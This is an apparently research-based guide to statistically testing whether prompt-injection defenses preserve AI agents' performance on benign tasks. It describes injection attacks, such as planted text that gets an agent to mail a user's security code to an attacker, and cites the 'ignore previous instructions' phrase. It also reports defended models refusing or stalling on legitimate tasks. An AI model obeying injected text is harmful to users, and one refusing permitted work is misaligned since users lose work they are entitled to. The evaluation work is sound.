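# How to show that a prompt-injection defense does not meaningfully reduce an AI agent's performance on benign tasks

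## What the claim says and why "no significant difference" does not support it

A prompt-injection defense makes it harder for an outsider to take over an AI agent through the material it reads. Developers who propose one usually claim that attacks succeed less often and that the agent still does its ordinary work about as well as before. The second claim is that performance does not drop much, which requires a different kind of evidence than a claim of improvement. Clinical researchers face the same problem when a new drug is gentler or simpler to take than the standard one and they need to know that it is not much less effective. Their method, noninferiority testing, carries over to agents with little change.

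### Agents, injections and defenses

An agent here is a large language model connected to tools such as an email account, a calendar or a bank's payment system. It carries out a user's request by calling tools, using each result to choose the next call until the job is done. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test environment built around 97 such requests, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file or counting the appointments on a given day. The model receives both the request and the tool outputs as text, and has no formal way to tell instructions from data. Prompt injection exploits that weakness. An attacker plants an instruction in a web page, an email or another tool output, and the agent may carry it out with the user's permissions, for instance by mailing the user's security code to the attacker.

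The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) selected 41 papers on prompt-injection defenses. The simplest kind of defense adds text to the prompt. The developer puts markers around every tool output and tells the model to ignore instructions between them, or repeats the user's request after each output. But tool outputs also contain instructions that the agent ought to follow, such as a web form's instruction to enter the code from a confirmation email, and a model that ignores every instruction between the markers will skip those too.

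Detectors and filters sit outside the model and classify each tool output as clean or suspicious. *AgentVisor* (2026) notes that many of them end the interaction when they flag something, so every false alarm on harmless content leaves the user's task unfinished. The detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tried raised enough false alarms to markedly lower the agent's performance on benign tasks.

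A third approach is to train the model itself to resist planted instructions. Such training discourages the model from acting on what tools return and gives it much less practice at acting on legitimate guidance from the same source. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a password-change task in which the original model fetched the verification code through its tools and finished, while the trained model stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to complete the task without help. The damage can begin before any tool output arrives. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) examined the first step of benign tasks, where Llama-3-8B produced a valid action in 96.9% of cases. The rate fell to 22.7% with the training defense StruQ, mostly because of malformed tool calls, and to 52.6% with another, SecAlign, because of refusals. Meta's version of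 SecAlign, on the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B, reached 94.8%, so the harm depends on the particular defense and not on training as such.

Some system designs restrict the actions an agent can take without changing the model. In one simple version, the agent picks the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted content. If the task is to summarize emails, it picks only the tool for reading them, so it can't follow an injected instruction to send one. This design fails on benign tasks when the result of one tool call determines which tool is needed next.

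Some performance losses appear only on certain tasks. For example, a model translating a document should translate any instructions the document contains. A model that leaves out an instruction has failed the task, but it gets the same attack score as one that translates it, because neither obeyed it. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents tasks that distinguish the two behaviors. SecAlign raised the share of cases in which Llama 3.3 70B did not obey the planted text from 47.8% to 99.3%. But when the task required handling that text as data, the share of cases in which the model did not ignore it fell from 96.5% to 71.0%.

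### Three rates and one claim

Evaluators therefore report more than one number. Benign utility is the share of user tasks an agent completes when no attack is present. Utility under attack is the share it completes when injected instructions are present. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as completed under attack only if the attack causes no side effects, while other papers count it even if there are side effects. The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

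The three measures can move quite differently. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured all of them for the detector PromptGuard on the small model Qwen3-4B. Against a planted order to ignore previous instructions, PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 25.24% to zero, but utility under attack fell from 45.95% to 19.52%. Benign utility rose slightly, from 61.86% to 63.92%, or two more tasks out of 97. A low attack success rate on its own is weak evidence of a good defense, because an agent that stops calling tools gives an attacker little to exploit but also gets nothing done. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticizes the benchmark InjecAgent for having no utility measure, so nobody can use it to judge how much a defense reduces utility.

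Most claims of preserved benign utility resemble the requirement set by He and colleagues, that a defended model complete clean tasks at a rate "comparable to" the undefended one. Testing such a claim requires a number for "comparable". Let D be the true difference in benign utility, defended minus undefended, so that a loss is negative. Let m, the margin, be the largest acceptable loss, which the evaluator fixes before seeing any results. The claim is then that D is greater than −m. D refers to the whole class of work that the benchmark tasks represent, so the score difference on one benchmark is only an estimate of it.

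### What an ordinary test leaves open

Suppose an evaluator runs both agents once on the same 100 tasks. The undefended agent passes 70 and the defended agent passes 66, so the estimated difference is −4 percentage points. There are 9 losses (only the undefended agent passed), 5 gains (only the defended agent passed), and 86 tasks on which the two agents had the same result.

The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test. It assumes that the defense makes no difference (the null hypothesis), so each of the 14 tasks on which the agents disagree was as likely to be a gain as a loss. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. For a 9 to 5 split it is about 0.42, far above the customary threshold of 0.05. The evaluator could truthfully report "no significant difference" but would be wrong to conclude from it that the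 defense preserves utility.

A confidence interval shows what is wrong with that step. If the evaluation were repeated many times, 90% of the 90% confidence intervals would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from about −10 to +2 points. The data are about equally consistent with a defense that slightly improves the agent's performance and one that lowers it by eight points, and even a ten-point loss remains possible.

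A significance test often misses a real loss when its power, the probability that it detects a real difference, is low. Suppose that on 10% of tasks an agent succeeds only without the defense, and on 5% it succeeds only with it, so the defense lowers its true success rate by five percentage points. With 100 tasks, McNemar's test would detect this drop in slightly fewer than one in five evaluations. A smaller benchmark can miss a much larger drop. If the defended agent fails 5 tasks on a 20-task benchmark that the undefended agent passes, and gains none, its score falls by 25 percentage points, but the p-value is still 0.06. If a non-significant result counted as proof that a defense does no harm, evaluators could make that result more likely by running fewer tasks.

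None of this is controversial among statisticians. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant p-value is consistent both with equivalence and with too little power to detect a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) makes the same point, "Detection is not certification", about model compression, where developers shrink a model and report that nothing was lost. Singh examined 16 such claims, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also found that in 128 of 145 comparisons where the compressed and original models had identical accuracy, the two models got different sets of questions right.

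A significant result can also mislead, because with enough tasks a test will detect a loss too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, tested whether language models do equally well on Korean and English versions of its puzzles, with an equivalence margin of ten points either way. On 900 paired items per model, McNemar's test found a significant difference for four of twelve models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, and all twelve models met the standard for equivalence.

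### Reversing the burden of proof

Noninferiority testing changes the starting assumption. In the ordinary test the two hypotheses are:

- null: D = 0, the defense makes no difference;
- alternative: D ≠ 0, it makes some difference.

In the noninferiority test they are:

- null: D ≤ −m, the defense costs m points or more;
- alternative: D > −m, it costs less than m, if it costs anything.

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the same pair of hypotheses for medicines. The null hypothesis is now that the loss is unacceptable, and the evaluator needs data to overturn it. Too few tasks give a confidence interval too wide to reject the null hypothesis, so a small benchmark no longer works in the defense's favor. Power is now the probability of confirming noninferiority when the true difference has some stated acceptable value, such as zero.

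Noninferiority holds if the lower bound of the confidence interval is above −m. Using a 90% interval is equivalent to a one-sided test at 5%, so a defense whose true loss is exactly m would pass about one time in twenty. In the example the lower bound is about −10.1, so the defense fails with a margin of five points and narrowly fails with a margin of ten. FDA practice is stricter and uses a 95% interval, which is equivalent to a one-sided test at 2.5% and moves the lower bound to about −11.3. With a margin of 11 points, the defense would pass using the 90% interval but fail using the 95% interval, which is a good reason to choose the confidence level along with the margin.

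This claim differs from superiority, which means that D is above zero, and from equivalence, which means that D lies between −m and +m. Under equivalence, a large gain counts against the claim as much as a large loss. That suits a generic drug that has to imitate the original, an example from *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011), or a compressed model offered as interchangeable with the full one. It suits a defense poorly, because a gain in benign utility is no reason to reject a defense. Several of the defenses that Debenedetti and colleagues tested produced such a gain, presumably because they put more emphasis on the user's original request.

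A defense doesn't need to be superior on benign tasks, since people adopt it for its security. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) recommends noninferiority for comparing two models in this situation, where the candidate has advantages that the performance score does not capture. This argument holds only if the defense stops some attacks, because otherwise it has no security benefit to offset even a one-point loss.

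### The verdicts an interval can give

An interval can lie in six positions relative to zero and −m. The table uses a five-point margin and 90% intervals. "Better" and "worse" mean that the interval excludes zero.

| Interval for D, in points | Compared with zero | Noninferior (m = 5)? | Equivalent within ±5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 to +6 | better | yes, and superior | not shown |
| −3 to +2 | no significant difference | yes | yes |
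| −4 to −1 | worse | yes | yes |
| −10 to +2 | no significant difference | inconclusive | not shown |
| −9 to −1 | worse | inconclusive | not shown |
| −12 to −6 | worse | no: the loss exceeds the margin | no |

Two of these intervals contain zero, so an ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case. The interval from −3 to +2 establishes noninferiority, but the interval from −10 to +2 is compatible with a loss twice the margin.

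The interval from −4 to −1 often confuses people because the defended agent is both demonstrably worse and noninferior. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains this by separating statistical from practical significance. The loss is real, but smaller than the loss that would matter. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations*, used 95% intervals to reclassify 182 comparisons from trials in leading medical journals. The new treatment was significantly worse but counted as noninferior in 3 comparisons, and significantly worse but officially "inconclusive" in another 15. Only 4 comparisons were classified as "inferior". They see this as a systematic bias toward the new treatment. For a defense, the evaluator can address this in one sentence by reporting that the agent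 loses between one and four points and that the margin allows five.

A result is inconclusive when the data neither rule out an unacceptable loss nor establish one. Schumi and Wittes warn that the opposite of "non-inferior" is "not non-inferior", which is a weaker statement than "inferior". Authors are tempted to describe such results as reassuring, and Axelsson counts that kind of spin among the particular dangers of non-inferiority designs. Inconclusive results are also common on benchmarks of ordinary size. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* audits how language models' confidence scores change with the measurement set-up. It reports three comparisons on 198 questions, all inconclusive at the margin fixed beforehand, including one whose interval excluded zero.

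## Choosing benign tasks and scoring them

A noninferiority test can detect a performance loss only if its tasks expose it. If most of the tasks contain nothing that the defense reacts to, or if the agent would fail them even without the defense, the agent scores about the same with and without it, and the defense passes. Careless scoring has a similar effect. Such flaws make it easier to show noninferiority, whereas they would make it harder to show an improvement.

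The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference shows that a trial could detect one, but finding noninferiority does not, because an insensitive trial can produce that result even when the drug is inferior. For agents, assay sensitivity means that the evaluation would have detected a defense that meaningfully reduced performance on benign tasks.

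### How a loss disappears

Including tasks that a defense doesn't affect makes the measured performance loss smaller. Suppose a defense acts only on outside content, such as web pages and emails, and lowers the agent's success rate by 10 percentage points on tasks that involve such content. If 60% of the benchmark's tasks involve outside content, the success rate over the whole benchmark falls by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. If only 40% do, it falls by 4 points, and the defense may pass a test that allows a loss of up to 5 points.

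Six points is correct if 60% of the agent's real work also involves outside content. It is wrong if the benchmark has a smaller share of such tasks than the real work does. An evaluator who doesn't know the real mix can restrict the main comparison to tasks in which the agent reads outside content, and limit the claim to those tasks.

Tasks that are too hard also hide losses, because a defense can't make an agent fail a task it would have failed anyway. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the same 60 tasks with and without DRIFT, a defense that plans the agent's steps in advance and checks departures from the plan. With DRIFT, GPT-4o's benign utility fell from 53.3% to 30.0%. Llama 3.3 70B solved only 10.0% of the tasks without DRIFT and 11.7% with it, a difference of one task, so an evaluator who tested only Llama would have seen no loss.

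Removing impossible tasks is reasonable if the filter doesn't depend on the results of the comparison. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested agents' memory on long conversations cut to their first 150 turns. Only 266 of the 999 questions still had all their evidence in the shortened text, and Bhowmik dropped the others before any run. Separate pilot runs can also identify impossible tasks. Keeping only the tasks that the undefended agent passed in the comparison biases the result against the defense, because the undefended agent then scores 100% by construction and every unlucky run of the defended agent looks like a loss.

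Scoring errors shrink the difference too. Suppose the checker returns the wrong verdict on a random share e of runs. An agent with true success rate p then scores p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which equals e + (1 − 2e)p, so a true difference D appears as (1 − 2e)D. With 10% errors, the six-point loss above appears as 4.8 points, just inside a five-point margin. Random errors also make the two agents' results disagree more often, which widens the confidence interval and makes noninferiority harder to show. This widening may matter more on a small benchmark, but on a large one the interval is narrow anyway, so the shrinkage makes the defense more likely to pass.

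The FDA guidance lists poor compliance (patients not taking the drug) first among the things that make a trial less sensitive. The equivalent here is a defense that never acts. Bhowmik tested four defenses against memory poisoning, an attack that plants false entries in an agent's long-term memory. Two blocked nothing in 2,250 conversation turns. One of these searched each turn for typical injection phrases and found none, which is some evidence that it doesn't block ordinary conversation. The other blocks turns that do not come from the user, but the dataset does not record where turns come from, so it could not have blocked anything. An evaluator should log how often a defense intervened on the benign tasks and check that it was able to intervene.

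### AgentDojo, the usual test bed

Most of the evidence on benign utility comes from AgentDojo. Its 97 user tasks fall into four suites: 40 in a workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. The agent works with 74 tools on simulated data. Each task comes with a short program that reads the agent's final answer, compares the environment before and after the run, and returns pass or fail. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed code over a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Fixed code also helps in benign runs because it adds no randomness to the scoring.

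AgentDojo's tasks are too favorable to some defenses. Li and colleagues count only 6 of the 97 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan after reading something. For "pay this bill", the agent can tell from the request alone that it will read a file and then send money. A defense that holds the agent to its first plan could therefore fail all six tasks and lose at most 6.2 percentage points. AgentDojo's tool outputs also rarely contain instructions that the agent ought to follow, so ignoring every instruction in them lowers the score only slightly.

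The scoring can also be faulty. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports implementation bugs and flawed success metrics in existing agent-security benchmarks, and provides a corrected version of AgentDojo. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so an evaluator should name the version used and run the agent with and without the defense on that same version.

A newer problem is that AgentDojo's tasks have become easy, so an impaired agent may still pass them. The best model that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024, GPT-4o, solved 69.0% of them. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested guard models around the agent Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with AgentDojo utility scores roughly between 84% and 94%. This problem is less serious than a starting score near zero, because a high score leaves plenty of room to fall.

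Task length can determine whether a defense passes. The average AgentDojo task takes about 3.5 steps. If a defense ruins one step in a hundred and the agent can't recover, an otherwise perfect agent loses 3.4 points on tasks of that length. On tasks of 7.1 steps, the AgentDyn average, it loses 6.9 points. With a five-point margin, the defense would therefore pass on AgentDojo but fail on AgentDyn, even if the evaluator measured both losses exactly.

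### Tasks in which outside content directs the agent

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to cover tasks that AgentDojo leaves out. It has 20 tasks each in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires the agent to adapt its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction along the way, so an agent that ignores all such instructions can't finish. For example, a shop may ask for a code that it has just emailed, or GitHub may reject an upload and tell the agent to download the latest changes first.

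The table shows GPT-4o's results on benign tasks, converted from percentages to tasks.

| Defense | Tasks passed, of 60 | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | |
| Repeating the user's request | 38 | +10.0 |
| PromptGuard2 (detector) | 36 | +6.7 |
| Marking tool outputs | 33 | +1.7 |
| DRIFT | 18 | −23.3 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 6 | −43.3 |
| Tool filter | 5 | −45.0 |
| Progent (tool permissions) | 4 | −46.7 |
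| ProtectAI (detector) | 0 | −53.3 |
| CaMeL | 0 | −53.3 |

The tool filter loses many tasks because it chooses the agent's tools from the request, before the agent knows that it will need its inbox for a code. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that the same design kept GPT-4o at 73.1% on AgentDojo. CaMeL loses tasks because it turns the request into a fixed program before it reads anything. Its score of zero should be treated with some caution, because Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo* that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each AgentDyn suite. The gains at the top of the table come from six tasks or fewer and could be due to chance.

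AgentDyn errs in the opposite direction from AgentDojo, since an agent's real work does not always depend on instructions from strangers. If one real task in ten resembled AgentDyn's and the rest were unaffected, the tool filter's 45-point loss would come to 4.5 points overall. An evaluator can describe the mix of tasks using three categories from Ma and colleagues: requests that specify everything, requests that leave some details to outside content ("pay the amount on the invoice"), and requests that leave the action itself open ("do what Bob's email asks"). They place 18, 30 and 12 of AgentDyn's tasks in these categories, respectively. A defense has little opportunity to reduce performance on a benchmark with few tasks in the last two categories.

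*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows why the source of a detail matters. Some defenses estimate how strongly outside content influenced an action and treat strong influence as a sign of attack. The experiment used 24 pairs of identical, authorized actions, such as a transfer to Alice. In one version the user supplied a required value, such as Alice's account number, and in the other the agent got it from a legitimate tool. With both scoring models, the second version looked more like an attack in all 24 pairs. At a cutoff of zero, getting the value from the tool changed the decision from allow to flag in 20 pairs with one model and 18 with the other. Such a defense therefore does the least damage on tasks in which the user supplies every detail.

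Ahad and colleagues also ran a defense of this family, AttriGuard, from start to finish. AttriGuard checks whether the agent would still propose a tool call if outside content had less control over the agent. They used 14 tasks with three kinds of outside content: clean, in agreement with the user's request, or in conflict with it. For each kind of content, they ran each task five times with the defense and five times without it, which gives 70 runs with the defense and 70 without.

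| Outside content | Passed without AttriGuard, of 70 | Passed with AttriGuard, of 70 | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46 | 39 | −10.0 |
| Agrees with the user | 60 | 50 | −14.3 |
| Conflicts with the user | 40 | 46 | +8.6 |

The agreeing text helped the undefended agent considerably, and the defense lowered the score more there than on clean tasks. But the two losses differ by only three runs, and the 70 runs come from 14 tasks, so a single task that fails in all five repeats moves the score by 7.1 points. A real loss is plausible, but these figures don't show how large it is. The conflict condition resembles an attack, so it doesn't belong in a benign score. Pooling all three rows would shrink the loss to 5.2 points.

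The same 420 runs provide a check on pass/fail scoring. Ahad and colleagues separately recorded whether the action the user had authorized took effect. It did in 273 runs, of which 5 failed the task check, and it did not in 147 runs, of which 13 passed. They stress that the two scores measure different things. But if the evaluator cares about the authorized effect, errors at these rates would shrink a true difference between agents by about 11%. An evaluator can estimate the error rates with little effort by reading a sample of passes and failures without knowing which agent produced them.

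### A positive control

Good tasks make assay sensitivity likely, and a positive control tests for it. The closest medical case is a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause some side effect. Under the FDA guidance, such a trial should ordinarily include another treatment that does cause it. If the side effect does not appear with that treatment either, its absence with the new drug means little. For an agent, the positive control is a defense known to reduce performance on benign tasks, which the evaluator runs on the same tasks with the same model and scoring.

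The historical example is the injection detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested on AgentDojo in 2024. Its false alarms cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%, a loss of 27.5 points. AgentDojo can therefore reveal a harmful defense, at least when the harm is this large. *Indirect Prompt Injections* also gives 41.5% for the detector but 83.0% for undefended GPT-4o, which would make the loss 41.5 points. The identical detector score suggests that someone reused the old figure and remeasured only the baseline. A control is useful only if the evaluator runs it afresh, alongside the other two agents.

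Under the guidance, researchers can also argue that earlier trials of the same design regularly detected such effects. This argument is weaker for agents because the model usually changes between evaluations, and a benchmark that exposed harm in one model may not expose it in the next.

Other defenses could also serve as the control. With the ProtectAI detector, none of the 12 models in AgentDyn passed more than one of the 60 tasks. Ahad and colleagues report that AgentWatcher, a monitor that looks for rule violations in influential text, lowered utility from 60% to 28% on 200 inputs. The control should harm performance in roughly the same way as the defense under test might. If the concern is that training has made a model hesitant, a model trained with SecAlign would be a better control than a detector that ends runs, because detecting the harm from ended runs is little evidence that the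 tasks would reveal hesitancy.

A control that causes a catastrophic loss shows only that the benchmark can detect very large losses. With a margin of five points, the evaluator also needs to know whether the benchmark would detect a loss of eight or ten. The evaluator can produce such a loss by switching the harmful detector on for a random third of the tasks, which reduces the expected loss from 27.5 points to about 9. If this weakened control passes as noninferior, the evaluation lacks sensitivity, and the real defense's pass is weak evidence that it preserves performance. If the control's result is inconclusive, there are probably too few tasks.

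### Which runs count as failures

Some runs go wrong in ways that a task's checker does not cover, and the evaluator has to decide how to score them before the comparison. It is sensible to count a problem as a failure if a real user of the defended agent would also face it, and to rerun the task if the test equipment was at fault.

| What happens | How to score it |
|---|---|
| The defense ends the run | failure |
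| The agent refuses, or stops with the task unfinished | failure |
| The agent makes malformed tool calls and does not recover | failure |
| The agent asks for confirmation | failure if nobody can answer; otherwise approve, continue and count the request |
| The run exceeds a preset limit on steps, tokens or time | failure, with the same limit for both agents |
| The model provider returns a server error, or the test environment crashes | rerun the task with both agents |
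| A model call inside the defense fails because of a server error | rerun the task with both agents |

When a defense blocks a tool call, the evaluator should let the run continue and score how it ends, because the agent may still complete the task. In the conflict condition of the AttriGuard experiment, the defense blocked 13 unauthorized actions, and the agent then completed the authorized action in 12 of those cases. The defense also blocked 9 legitimate actions, and the agent recovered from none of them.

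Requests for confirmation need the most thought, because benchmarks usually have no user to answer them. Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask before an unexpected step, so they added an instruction to "Complete all tasks automatically without requesting user confirmation." This is fair if the agents with and without the defense both receive it, but the result then applies to an agent that works unattended. If the deployed product asks its users for confirmation, a scripted user who approves legitimate requests is more realistic. The number of requests should then be reported alongside the score, since an agent that asks before every step would otherwise score perfectly.

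Timeouts count as failures because a defense that makes extra model calls may be too slow. Provider congestion can also cause timeouts, and limiting steps or tokens instead of time avoids that ambiguity. Rate-limit errors are ambiguous in the same way. A defense that makes many calls will hit rate limits more often, and those errors count against it if the deployed system would face the same limits. The evaluator should rerun the affected tasks if the errors came from a test account with lower limits.

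A rerun should include both agents, even if the error affected only one. Otherwise one agent gets a second attempt, perhaps weeks later and on a model that the provider has since changed. When Bhowmik reran old code on one conversation, the agent stored 225 memories, compared with 282 in the original run. The decision to rerun should depend on the error log, never on the score. The evaluator should also cap the number of attempts, count a task that still has no valid run as a failure for both agents, and report the number of reruns for each agent.

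Errors inside the defense are easy to miss. In an earlier version of Bhowmik's code, when a defense's call to its model failed even after retries, the program treated the content as harmless. This switched the defense off for that item without any sign in the results. The corrected code stops the run. The earlier version also ran the reranker, a defense that filters memories as the agent retrieves them, on a different model from the baseline. The reranker appeared to lose 4.4 points, 2.9 of which were attributed to the change of model in a later comparison. Logging which model answered each call would have revealed the mismatch.

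Automatic refusal detection also needs checking. Bhowmik's study included trick questions that the agent should decline to answer, and a program searched the replies for typical refusal phrases. A human annotator labeled 52 answers that the program had marked as failures and found that 17 were correct refusals worded differently. On ordinary tasks, the program would miss such refusals and count them as answers. If a defense changes the model's phrasing, the error rates will differ between the agents with and without it, and pairing the tasks will not cancel the errors.

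### Costs that a pass/fail score misses

A defended agent can complete every task and still be worse to use. Bhowmik's reranker, for example, used a model to judge whether to trust each retrieved memory, without showing that model the question. Answer accuracy changed by +0.6 points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8), so the reranker would count as noninferior with a five-point margin, although the data come from only five conversations. Yet it withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, only 2 contained any reason for distrust, and 26 were relevant to the question. In 3 of those 26 cases, the defended agent answered incorrectly and the undefended agent answered correctly.

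The false quarantine rate, the share of harmless items that a defense blocks or withholds, measures this. It was 2.2% for the reranker and 0.4% for a detector that screened each conversation turn before the agent stored anything. The rate doesn't replace measuring task success, because most of the withheld memories made no difference to the answer. But it does indicate what might happen on harder questions, where the agent needs everything it has retrieved.

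Extra computation is easier to measure. The turn-by-turn detector used 1.5% more tokens than the undefended agent, the reranker 3.0%, and all four defenses together 4.5%. Bhowmik reports tokens because provider rate limits distort time measurements, but delay still matters to users. In Ahad and colleagues' reconstruction of the CausalArmor defense, 18 of 26 benign decisions triggered the cleaning step, which took about 2.4 seconds on average.

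The evaluator should set a separate limit for each of these overheads, alongside the margin for benign utility. Combining them into a single score would let a gain in one offset a loss in another, but a lower token bill doesn't help a user who has to approve six steps of a simple payment.

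## Setting the largest acceptable loss

The results of an evaluation show how large the loss might be, but not how much loss people would accept for better security. The margin, which is the largest acceptable loss, therefore has to be based on something other than the results. An evaluator who picks it after seeing them can make almost any defense pass. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, the defense would have passed with a margin of 11 points.

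### Guidance from medicine and psychology

The international guideline ICH E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), tells drug researchers to state the margin in the trial protocol. It defines the margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference, which should be smaller than the differences by which the established drug beat its comparators in earlier trials.

The FDA's 2016 guidance on noninferiority trials defines two quantities. M1 is the whole effect that the established drug can be assumed to have compared with a placebo. M2 is the largest part of that effect that doctors would agree to lose. Suppose earlier trials show that the old drug prevents at least 10 deaths per 1,000 patients. A new drug that prevents 10 fewer than the old one may do nothing, so M1 is 10. If doctors insist on keeping half of the benefit, M2 is 5. Researchers need M1 because most noninferiority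 trials have no placebo group. They estimate it from earlier trials and have to assume that the old drug still works as well as it did then.

An evaluator of agents doesn't need that assumption, because the undefended agent runs on the same tasks in the same experiment. But the undefended agent corresponds to the established drug, and the closest thing to a placebo is having no agent. Since having no agent completes no tasks, M1 would be the agent's entire benign utility. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of AgentDojo's tasks, so requiring a defense to preserve half of that utility would allow a loss of 34.5 points, and even the detector whose false alarms lowered utility by 27.5 points could pass.

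A more useful upper limit on the loss is the agent's advantage over whatever its users would otherwise choose. If the agent completes 70% of tasks and a cheaper model completes 62%, a defense that lowers the agent's completion rate by eight percentage points removes the reason to pay for the better model. M2, the largest loss judged acceptable, applies directly to agents because it doesn't depend on a placebo.

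Psychologists call the equivalent threshold the smallest effect size of interest. Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018), in *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, prefer to justify it with reasons from outside the data. One of their examples is a study of whether women's faces redden during the fertile phase of the menstrual cycle as a signal to men. The signal can work only if men can see it, so the smallest effect that matters is the smallest visible change in redness. They consider generic labels such as "small" and "medium" effects the weakest justification. Choosing a five-point margin because five is a round number is no stronger.

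### Weighing failed tasks against successful attacks

The most direct argument for a margin compares what the defense saves with what it costs. Let a be the share of tasks in which the agent meets an injection, r the reduction in the attack success rate, H the average harm of a successful attack, and C the average cost of a failed task. Per task, the defense saves a × r × H and costs L × C, where L is the loss of benign utility. The two are equal when

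L = a × r × H / C.

Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an injection and the defense cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 5%. A successful attack costs $500 on average and a failed task costs $5. Over 1,000 tasks, the defense prevents 0.35 successful attacks and saves $175, the cost of 35 failed tasks. The break-even loss is therefore 3.5 percentage points. If the defense also adds two cents of computation to every task, the savings fall to $155 and the break-even loss falls to 3.1 points.

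A defense at the break-even point of 3.5 points has no net benefit, so the margin should be lower. Setting it at half that, 1.75 points, guarantees that the defense keeps at least half of its value before running costs. This applies the reasoning behind M2 to the benefit of the defense, where it makes more sense than it does for benign utility.

The formula's weak point is a, the share of tasks in which the agent meets an injection. Few developers know this share, and the break-even loss is proportional to it. At one task in 10,000, the break-even loss is 0.35 points, which is too small for most benchmarks to measure. At one in 100, it is 35 points, and users would probably abandon the agent long before its performance fell that far. The value of r is also uncertain, because attackers can adapt to a defense in ways that a fixed set of test attacks doesn't capture. Finally, an average hides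 rare disasters, so a bank might reasonably accept more failed tasks than the formula allows in order to avoid one ruinous leak.

C depends on how the agent fails. A refusal that the user notices at once may waste a minute, whereas a payment of the wrong amount may do much more harm. The calculation is therefore more useful for ruling out margins than for choosing one. It is still worth publishing with its inputs, because a reader whose agent handles payments instead of calendar entries can substitute their own.

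### What people already treat as an improvement

A developer who would switch models for a gain of three points can't call a loss of three points negligible. Past decisions like this set an upper limit on the margin, and they are easier to find than estimates of how much damage an attack would do. ICH E9 similarly advises keeping the margin below the differences seen in earlier trials.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) bases its margin on an improvement claimed by a system's developers. The system, LatentMAS, has one agent pass its internal state (its key-value cache) to the next agent instead of writing text. Its developers reported an average gain of 2.8% over the text version across nine benchmarks and credited the "latent thoughts" in the cache. Cheng and colleagues gave the receiving agent the cache from a different question and tested whether its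 accuracy stayed within 2.8 percentage points of its accuracy with the right cache. It did in all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark. The margin is easy to interpret because a pass shows that having the right cache contributes less than the gain the developers credited to it.

The choice of anchor is debatable. Cheng and colleagues used the average gain because the gains on individual tasks had no measure of uncertainty and ranged from −1.6 to +2.3 points for the models and benchmarks they audited. A negative gain yields no margin. But 2.8 points is larger than any of those individual gains. Where the developers claimed a gain of 2.3 points, the right cache could account for the whole improvement and its effect would still fall within the margin.

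They also mention a concurrent audit of the same system that used a margin of one point and could not establish equivalence. By their own 90% intervals, before any correction for multiple tests, only two of the seven combinations would have passed at that margin. Both margins are defensible. The 2.8-point margin tests whether the cache explains the advertised gain, while the one-point margin tests whether the right cache matters much at all. For a defense, a claim that performance is "preserved" is closer to the second, so the margin should be somewhat smaller than the smallest gain that developers act on.

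### Points or a share of the baseline

A margin can be absolute, such as five percentage points, or relative to the undefended agent's performance. A relative margin can limit either the share of the undefended agent's successes that are lost or the percentage increase in failures. The table shows the lowest benign utility that each margin allows.

| Rule | Undefended agent completes 90% | Undefended agent completes 50% |
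|---|---|---|
| Lose less than 5 points | 85% | 45% |
| Lose less than 10% of completed tasks | 81% | 45% |
| Add less than 10% to the failures | 89% | 45% |

The rules allow the same loss at a baseline of 50% but different losses at 90%. At 90%, losing a tenth of the completed tasks nearly doubles the failure rate, from 10% to 19%, and people who rely on the agent would notice. The third rule allows only one extra failure per 100 tasks at that baseline, but a benchmark needs a great many tasks to confirm that the loss is that small.

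An absolute margin is too loose when the baseline is low. Llama 3.3 70B completed 10.0% of the AgentDyn tasks without a defense, so a five-percentage-point margin would allow a defense to halve that rate.

Absolute margins are easier to test and explain, and an evaluator who cares about a relative loss can usually convert it to an absolute margin beforehand. If a pilot run suggests a baseline of about 80%, a relative loss of 5% becomes a margin of four points. The evaluator should then keep that margin even if the baseline is later measured at 76% or 84%. It would be a mistake to take 5% of the observed score and treat the result as a fixed margin, because the observed score depends partly on chance, and so would the margin. Alternatively, the evaluator can test the relative claim directly. For a limit of 10%, this means showing that the defended agent's true success rate exceeds 0.9 times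 the undefended agent's.

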